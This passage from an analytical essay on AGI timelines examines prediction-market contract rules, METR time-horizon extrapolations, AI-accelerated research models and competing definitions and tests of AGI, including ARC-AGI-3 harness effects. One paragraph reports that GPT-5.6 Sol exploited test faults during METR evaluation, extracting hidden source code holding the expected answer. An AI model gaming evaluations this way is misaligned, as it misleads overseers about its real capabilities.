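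By 26 October the weak question's 25 percent date was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date is possible because the rules count from the day a system's abilities become public, even if judges decide later. Some forecasters may therefore think that Astra, released on 3 September, already qualifies and that nobody has yet run the tests. Others may not have updated their forecasts. Either way, the September 2027 median combines a forecast about AI with one about whether anyone will test a frontier model on a 1984 video game.

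Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record in competitions, avoided part of this problem. Its update of 24 January 2023 defined the arrival of AGI as the development of a system *capable* of passing an adversarial Turing test against humans who are in the top 5 percent and have access to experts on various topics (Samotsvety, 2023). Nobody has to hold the test, so a discontinued contest can't delay the date, but it is less clear who would decide that AGI had arrived. The team's usually quoted forecast is a 28 percent chance by 2030. Its members discussed the update before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the forecast is even older than the answers in AI Impacts' latest survey.

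### What a market price measures

On a prediction market, a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent values the share at 20 cents, and will buy at 14 cents and sell at 26. Trading moves the price until buying and selling balance. "Yes" shares in Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* trade at 14 cents, so the site displays a probability of 14 percent.

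That contract pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI. The rules, which the tracking site Struct reproduces, give priority to official information from OpenAI but also allow a consensus of credible reporting. They don't define AGI or require any test. "Yes" shares would therefore pay out if OpenAI declared an ordinary chatbot to be AGI, but not if it built a system in November that met even Hassabis's definition and kept it secret until January.

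Kalshi's version has a more misleading title. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which offers the contract through a cryptocurrency wallet, shows that it also depends on an announcement, with OpenAI as the source for verification. In April 2026 traders put the chance at 15 percent before 2027, 26 percent before 2028 and 44 percent before 2030. These figures are for an announcement, but a news report could easily present the last one as the chance that OpenAI will build AGI this decade. Traders may think that chance is higher or lower than 44 percent, because OpenAI could avoid the term for legal reasons or use it early for marketing.

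Brockman's comments at the Astra launch came close to meeting Polymarket's terms, since OpenAI's president could count as an official representative. But he was giving a personal view, and the opening of OpenAI's launch post calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" without mentioning AGI. Four days later, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still discussed what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027, which suggests that Brockman's comments had not settled the contract.

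According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, Polymarket settles disagreements about such a remark through a system run by UMA, a cryptocurrency project. Someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless another person challenges it. If it is challenged, holders of UMA's tokens, rather than AI experts, vote on the dispute. ClearMarket also notes that the rules have no tie-break for conflicting sources. A trader considering a "Yes" share therefore has to predict both what OpenAI will say and how others will interpret it.

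Huang made a firmer statement than Brockman that weekend, writing on X that Astra had achieved AGI (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). But he doesn't speak for OpenAI, so his post couldn't settle a contract on what OpenAI announces. It shouldn't settle Kalshi's broader contract either, which requires a company to announce that it has itself achieved AGI. The rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* exclude phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI". They are clearer than Polymarket's wording, but the outcome still depends only on what a company says. The contract has traded at 73 percent for an announcement before 2031. Because the rules cover both public and private companies, part of that price may reflect the chance that a little-known start-up makes a claim few people believe.

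Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are constantly "gaming resolution criteria". It considers specialised AI forecasters more promising and says they now match or beat the best human forecasters on conventional questions. They may be cheaper and faster than a crowd, but they would still need someone to define AGI before they could forecast when it will arrive.

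### Thin trading and locked-up money

Market prices are most informative when many people with money at stake look for mistakes. By June 2026, only 504 traders had used Polymarket's OpenAI contract, and its total volume was $78,000, or about $155 per trader. Struct put the money available to trade against at $9,139, so one determined buyer could have moved the price noticeably. A Polymarket contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of June had a volume of $3.15 million, about 40 times that of the OpenAI contract. An earlier contract with the same wording as the OpenAI one, but for 2024, also drew more trading, reaching $907,000, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*.

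Another problem with long contracts is that traders can't collect their winnings until the outcome is known. In April 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 44 percent chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2030, so a sceptic could bet against it by paying 56 cents for a "No" share, ignoring fees. The same 56 cents in a safe investment at 4 percent a year would grow to about 65 cents by the end of 2029. The bet is therefore worth making only if the sceptic thinks the chance of *no* announcement is above 65 percent, or equivalently, that the chance of one is below 35 percent.

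An optimist faces the same problem. The 44 cents for a "Yes" share would grow to about 51 cents if invested elsewhere, so buying makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 51 percent. People with estimates between 35 and 51 percent have no financial reason to buy and hold either share, so the price can stay at 44 cents even if most of them think it is wrong. An exchange that pays interest on open bets would narrow this range. Traders can also sell early, but then their profit depends on what others will pay for the share.

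## Dates derived from measured trends

Trend extrapolation starts from measurements of what AI systems can already do, whereas surveys, panels and markets collect people's opinions about when AGI will arrive. A forecaster chooses a measure, estimates how fast it has been growing, decides what value would count as human-level, and calculates when the measure will reach that value if growth continues. The dates mostly fall between 2027 and the early 2030s, much closer to the company leaders' forecasts than to the surveys'. The past growth is measured, but the human-level value is the forecaster's choice and continued growth is an assumption.

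### How METR times a task

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Each model attempts every task six times.

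Models succeed at most short tasks and fail at many long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, which has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours and whose 80 percent horizon was about 3.1 hours. Taking the first figure as exactly 16, those two points give a *k* of about 0.84. On that curve the model has a 12 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person a working month, and reaches 99 percent success only on tasks of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because a few broken tasks could distort them badly, so the four minutes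 is only a rough indication of how far "half the time" is from reliable.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

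### From 16 hours to a date

The number of months until a model reaches a target is

log₂(target / present horizon) × months per doubling

and the result depends heavily on the last number. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say that METR's horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The table uses four and seven, with a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000.

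| Horizon in March 2026 | Target | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50 percent success) | Working month | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 16 hours (50 percent success) | Working year | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 3.1 hours (80 percent success) | Working month | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 3.1 hours (80 percent success) | Working year | 9.3 | Spring 2029 | Summer 2031 |

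In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives the 80 percent horizon as four hours, which would make the dates in the last two rows less than three months earlier.

Nobody has shown that a system with a horizon of a month, or a year, would be AGI. But the choice of horizon affects the forecast date less than one might expect, because under exponential growth a target ten times as long takes only 3.3 more doublings. Even a threshold of ten-year projects at 50 percent success gives a date between August 2029 and spring 2032. Stronger objections are that the doubling may not continue and that software tasks may be a poor guide to other work.

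Chan and colleagues say that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long AI research projects in mid-2028. A horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 that doubled every three months would reach three working months by June 2027, about a year earlier.

At least one forecaster has already gone wrong by relying on the slower, long-run rate. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours, and she had added a little in case growth had sped up. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

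METR defends the exponential curve by saying it fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and METR points out that small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. So the measurements can't show when the growth will stop.

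### An uncertain starting point

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the first two rows of the table start from 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and it gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. At four months per doubling, the projected date for reaching a working month is August 2027 from the lower end of that interval and September 2026 from the upper end.

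METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough. In its January 2026 update, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in its progress report the next month it already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit, so the intervals become very wide. They were already wide for weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at 4 hours 49 minutes in a January 2026 note, with an interval from under two hours to over 20.

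The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data because METR often has only a few human attempts per task and ignores the failed ones. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case their times would understate how long those tasks are, and the horizon would be growing faster than it seems.

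Cheating is a much bigger problem than timing. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) puts the model's horizon anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how such attempts are scored. The higher figure would mean that a model had passed the working-month mark by June 2026, and the lower one that GPT-5.6 Sol was behind Mythos Preview. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half at the faster rate.

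METR has since turned to other kinds of test. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks relevant to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November, and add in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

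According to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse at tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon for coding is therefore a poor guide to when models will be able to decide which programs are worth writing.

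### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work, but it has found similar exponential trends outside software. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's but doubles at the same rate is 6.6 doublings behind. That is a lag of a little over two years if horizons double every four months, and almost four years if they double every seven. This would delay a general system, but not to anywhere near the 2040s.

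That calculation works only if the other fields keep pace, and there is reason to doubt that they do. METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score them, so they are the kind that companies can most easily train models on. *How to game the METR plot* makes this objection to the older version of the test, where many of the longer tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises. Companies can distort METR's chart without aiming at it if they train models to be good at the same things.

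Naam compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies. He finds that models succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected some difference, because an expert who already knows a project works faster than the newcomers METR times, but Naam says the expected gap was at most about tenfold.

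The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) make it possible to check the growth as well as the level. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these percentages, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, gives the following rough horizons:

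| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 |

Measured at a 50 percent success rate, agents improved almost as fast on real research as on METR's tasks. At that pace of improvement, they would manage tasks one working month long in spring 2029 and one working year long in late 2030. At an 80 percent success rate they hardly improved, and the same method gives a date of about 2041 for tasks one working month long. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Naam emphasises the 80 percent figures and concludes that the famous charts are wrong, but someone looking only at the 50 percent figures could reasonably conclude that the charts are roughly right about the pace.

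The 2041 date is too poorly supported to take seriously as a forecast, because it comes from four percentages and the 80 percent points lie far below the range of tasks those percentages cover. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. If staff assigned harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress.

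The same report has figures for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks. The best models gain 14 points a year by Epoch's figures and 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. Together these imply that the horizon doubles every 3.7 to 4.3 months. The pace is similar across benchmarks, but OpenAI's research tasks don't seem to follow it at 80 percent success.

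### The feedback argument

AI systems may instead speed up AI research. Each doubling would then take less time than the one before, and the dates in the first table would be too late.

Chan and colleagues explain how this could happen. As AI systems take over more research tasks, a company in effect gains researchers, who build better systems, which in turn add more researchers. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a human researcher a day. If models reached expert level and needed no more computing power to run than today's, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers.

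New ideas also get harder to find as a field advances, so more researchers don't guarantee faster progress. The paper models the balance for a company in which AI does all the research. If *A* is the quality of the software, then

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

where *λ* measures how much additional research labour speeds up progress, and *β* how quickly further improvements become harder. Progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*. The average estimates from three areas of AI research are 1.40 and 1.01, a difference of 0.39, so each doubling of *A* takes 2^−0.39, or 76 percent, as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 3.4 and the one after that 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

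The acceleration depends on that difference being positive, and the evidence for it is weak. In two of the three research areas, the 90 percent interval for *λ*/*β* extends below 1. If *λ* were 0.2 smaller than *β*, each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the last and the acceleration would fade. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from hardware. Chan and colleagues add that companies could run short of useful data or of computing power for experiments, that some tasks may be hard to automate, and that a large training run can take three months or more however clever its designers are.

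The calculation also begins only once AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that productivity gains are still below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI could speed up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. They think newer systems are probably approaching that level. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It reports that its agents succeed 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

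The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate of the speedup is about twofold (plausible range 1.3 to 3), and that METR attributes roughly 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research. Human researchers remain in charge and use the models mainly as assistants.

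Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, and the twofold figure suggests that it was right to. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

METR is unsure about the twofold figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training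 compute wasn't the cause, but spending on staff or experiments might still have contributed.

A twofold acceleration makes it harder to argue that AI has no effect on the pace of AI research, but even that doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. Anthropic still had its human researchers and huge quantities of hardware, and nobody has tested what would happen if those inputs stopped growing.

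Forecasters were cautious about a larger speed-up. Soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. It asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting growth in both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When asked to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups gave medians of 20.5 and 18 percent. Most respondents evidently didn't think a one-month horizon would be enough to triple the pace of progress so soon. The sample was tiny, and its members answered before the acceleration at Anthropic, so they might answer differently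 now.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project combines the time horizon with the feedback argument. Its model first extrapolates METR's trend to estimate when there will be an "automated coder", a system that could do all the coding at an AI company. It then estimates when AI will also match the best researchers at choosing which experiments to run, and later surpass people more widely. In the model, AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. Forecasters using it must decide how long a time horizon an automated coder would need and how much faster coding would speed up research. No benchmark measures either number, so two forecasters can get dates years apart from the same data.

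The project brought its forecasts forward in November 2026 because of METR's findings at Anthropic, according to the blogger Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi disagrees with the project and puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at "under 50%", which implies that the project now puts it at 50% or more. That milestone is narrower than AGI, and the project has a separate milestone for AI that can do all digital tasks.

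The project's scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster growth in the length of tasks that models can complete than has occurred so far. Naam says its chart showed that by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take several months. He quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most capable models available can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Even if "several months" means only two, the models are at least three doublings short, or about a year behind the scenario. Naam estimates that the scenario was off by a factor of more than 100 on the real tasks at OpenAI and Google.

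Research may be speeding up sooner than in the scenario. Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the twofold acceleration at Anthropic came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*. This comparison is looser, since growth on a benchmark index isn't the same as the speed of research. But if both assessments are right, the scenario was wrong that a large speed-up would need systems that could work alone for months. Anthropic seems to have got one from assistants that need supervision.

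### Do the trends support the company leaders?

Extrapolation from METR's tasks gives early dates partly because the tasks are all digital, so a forecaster doesn't have to allow time for robotics to advance, as AI Impacts' respondents do. The method also gives great weight to recent growth. The researchers whose answers gave the 2042 date responded three months before METR published its first time horizons, and many probably had no particular growth rate in mind.

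Sarma and colleagues argue that a shift towards earlier dates is stronger evidence when independent methods all show it, although all the methods have important weaknesses. The methods here overlap a great deal. The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements, and the rule that converts the Epoch index into time horizons comes from AI models that METR had tested, so these forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Sarma and colleagues also say that the influential forecasting models lack independent validation.

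The forecasts aren't fully independent of the companies either. METR relies on the companies for access to unreleased models and internal data. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. These ties don't show that the results are false. Zvi says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, so it was unlikely to have been looking for one.

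METR's work independently supports the company leaders' claim that AI is improving very quickly at software tasks. METR, an outside organisation, set the tasks, timed people on them and looked for cheating. Its results offer much less support for a date for AGI by Hassabis's definition. The 16-hour figure measures what a model can do in place of a capable newcomer who has just received the instructions. The main ability Hassabis considers missing is continual learning, which is how a newcomer becomes an experienced colleague after a year in the job. A model could keep doubling its score on METR's tasks without acquiring that ability.

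## Tests and definitions of human-level performance

Forecasters who use measured trends still have to define human-level performance by deciding which tasks the machine must do, which people it must match, how often it may fail, what it may cost, whether physical work counts and who judges the result. The definition that LEAP's experts used answers most of these questions. Most other definitions leave several open, so two people can apply the same definition to the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

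AGI also combines breadth and level of ability, which can vary separately. Musser points out in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the first large language models were general but barely articulate, the reverse of a pocket calculator, which is capable but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that breadth is enough. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them for. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term when AI was out of fashion, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He may be right, but forecasting a date for AGI requires choosing some level as the threshold.

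### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the wording hasn't changed since at least March 2019. The definition is attractive because a wage is good evidence that somebody wants the work done. The RAND team adopted a similar definition for its report.

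The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose office work accounts for 55 percent of a country's wages and 40 percent of its working hours, and a system outperforms people at all office work but no other work. The system would meet the definition if work is measured by wages, but not by hours. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work or say whether "humans" means average workers or good ones.

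The definition also has no base year. When machines become very good at some kind of work, its price tends to fall, and the work people still do takes up more of the economy. Most work in 1800 was farm work, and machines now outperform people at much of it, but few people would count that as progress toward AGI. A system could do most of the work people were paid for in 2025 but only a minority of the work that is valuable in 2040, so a judge would have to fix the list of work in advance.

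A contract needs a more precise definition than a mission statement does. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft used a threshold of $100 billion in profit, reportedly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. Accountants can measure profit, but a system's ability to generate it also depends on prices, competitors and regulation. A narrow system for placing advertisements might qualify, while one that could do brilliant scientific work might earn too little if rivals sold equally good systems at cost.

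Under new terms with Microsoft that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Besides ending the revenue sharing, the panel's confirmation before 2030 would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or the test they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition was unchanged.

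The panel was in place for six months and never had a declaration to verify. In April 2026 the companies made the payments independent of OpenAI's technology. The new terms also cap the total payments and let Microsoft keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Since then, no known contract has required anyone to decide whether AGI exists.

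### Levels and abilities

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale that rates breadth and performance separately. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *AGI — the goal*, a set of study notes, puts ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at the Emerging level and marks every higher level of general AI as not yet achieved.

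The scale lets people say how capable a system they expect, which a forecast of "AGI by 2029" leaves out. But Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks make up the wide range or how many of them a system must master. A model might be at the 95th percentile of programmers but the 20th percentile at remembering what a client asked for last week, so its level would depend on which tasks the judge included.

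*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies such a list. It defines AGI as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built that theory over a century by giving people many different tests and finding which results rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow it to some degree.

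The definition covers ten abilities worth ten points each, and most of them divide into smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, includes common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth two points each. Testers adapt questions from human intelligence tests, award points for each part and add them up, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
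|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 got most of its points for knowledge and language, and none for seeing, hearing or reasoning through unfamiliar problems. GPT-5 scored 30 points more, 19 of them for reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model got any points for storing long-term memories, which means learning from recent experience and retaining what was learned. For example, a person with this ability can take a correction on Monday and still follow it on Friday without a reminder.

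Extrapolating from these totals can easily produce a misleading forecast. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the two models' releases, and at that pace it would gain the remaining 43 points by early 2029, within Hassabis's October range. But three of the ten abilities didn't improve, and one of them was still at zero, so extrapolating each ability separately gives no date for reaching 100 percent.

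Critics have objected to the equal weights. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) offers illustrative alternatives, including 14 percent for reasoning, 13 percent each for mathematics and knowledge, 7 percent for long-term storage and 6 percent for speed. Under the full set, the same test results give GPT-4 a score of about 30 percent and GPT-5 about 64 percent.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging itself, because it lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. In people, a severe deficit in one ability usually causes serious difficulty in ordinary life. The alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten results on a scale from 0 to 1, then

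AGI_*p* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, which is 57 percent for GPT-5. Lower values of *p* reduce the result more when a model's scores are uneven. At *p* = 0.5, GPT-5 falls to 49 percent and GPT-4 to 15 percent. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero for both models because each has at least one score of zero.

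The choice of formula affects how far away AGI seems, but not whether a system has reached it. With any of these averages and any positive weights, a system scores 100 percent only if it gets full marks in all ten abilities.

More seriously, the definition doesn't state whether a system may wait for a person to tell it what to do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this point and adds that psychological theory can't justify every choice in the score. Hendrycks and colleagues had to decide for themselves how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight them. They also say that anyone can assess a system by hand, so two testers might give it different scores, with nobody to decide which is right.

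Scores for newer models are scarce. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to illustrate the definition. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* rates some newer models, but it uses a different set of 17 benchmarks, so its results can't be added to the earlier series of scores.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to reasoning about unfamiliar problems, the ability on which GPT-4 scored zero and GPT-5 scored seven. A player enters a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to explore it, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It excludes those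 who gave up, so it probably reflects somewhat better performance than a typical person's.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that determines what a model remembers between requests and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that they still fit in its context window.

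Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's features and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 percent at maximum effort on the standard harness. OpenAI had seen the same effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the title of its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's launch coverage made this mistake and that the fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 percent.

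It is harder to say which score should be compared with human performance. A person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so removing that memory from a model seems a strange way to make the comparison fair. But a harness can also do part of the model's work for it. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should need only the standard harness, and it will now publish both scores. A forecast that refers to ARC-AGI-3 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

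Astra was a big advance by either score, and with OpenAI's features it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. It still declined to call Astra AGI, consistent with its warning when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

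Its other reason is that the test covers less than the definition. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. People learn to manage a restaurant or calm an angry customer without these conditions. Success in the games is evidence that a system can learn some new skills quickly, but the definition requires it to be able to learn every skill a human can.

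"Efficiently" is also open to dispute. Astra needed few actions inside each game, but only after training on an enormous amount of text. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to train on the whole internet. Efficiency can also be measured by cost. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game before bonuses. At that rate, the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

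### Could anyone run the Einstein test?

ARC Prize uses games that ordinary people can solve, but Hassabis has suggested testing whether a model can make a major scientific discovery. The model would be trained only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Part of this would be easy to judge. Astronomers knew in the 19th century that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and examiners could check whether the model's equations give that figure. The mathematics of curved spaces existed too, and in 1907 Einstein had published his starting idea, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.

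Preparing the model would be much harder. Companies train today's models on far more text than survives in digital form from before 1911, so a failure might show only that the model had too little training data. Old books also come with modern introductions, catalogue notes and wrongly dated pages, and a few sentences about curved spacetime could give the answer away. The examiners could also give it away in the prompt. Einstein chose the problem himself, whereas asking the model for a theory of gravity consistent with relativity would already supply part of the solution. The examiners would need to fix the prompt and the number of attempts in advance, because one success in ten thousand tries, picked out by people who know the answer, would mean little.

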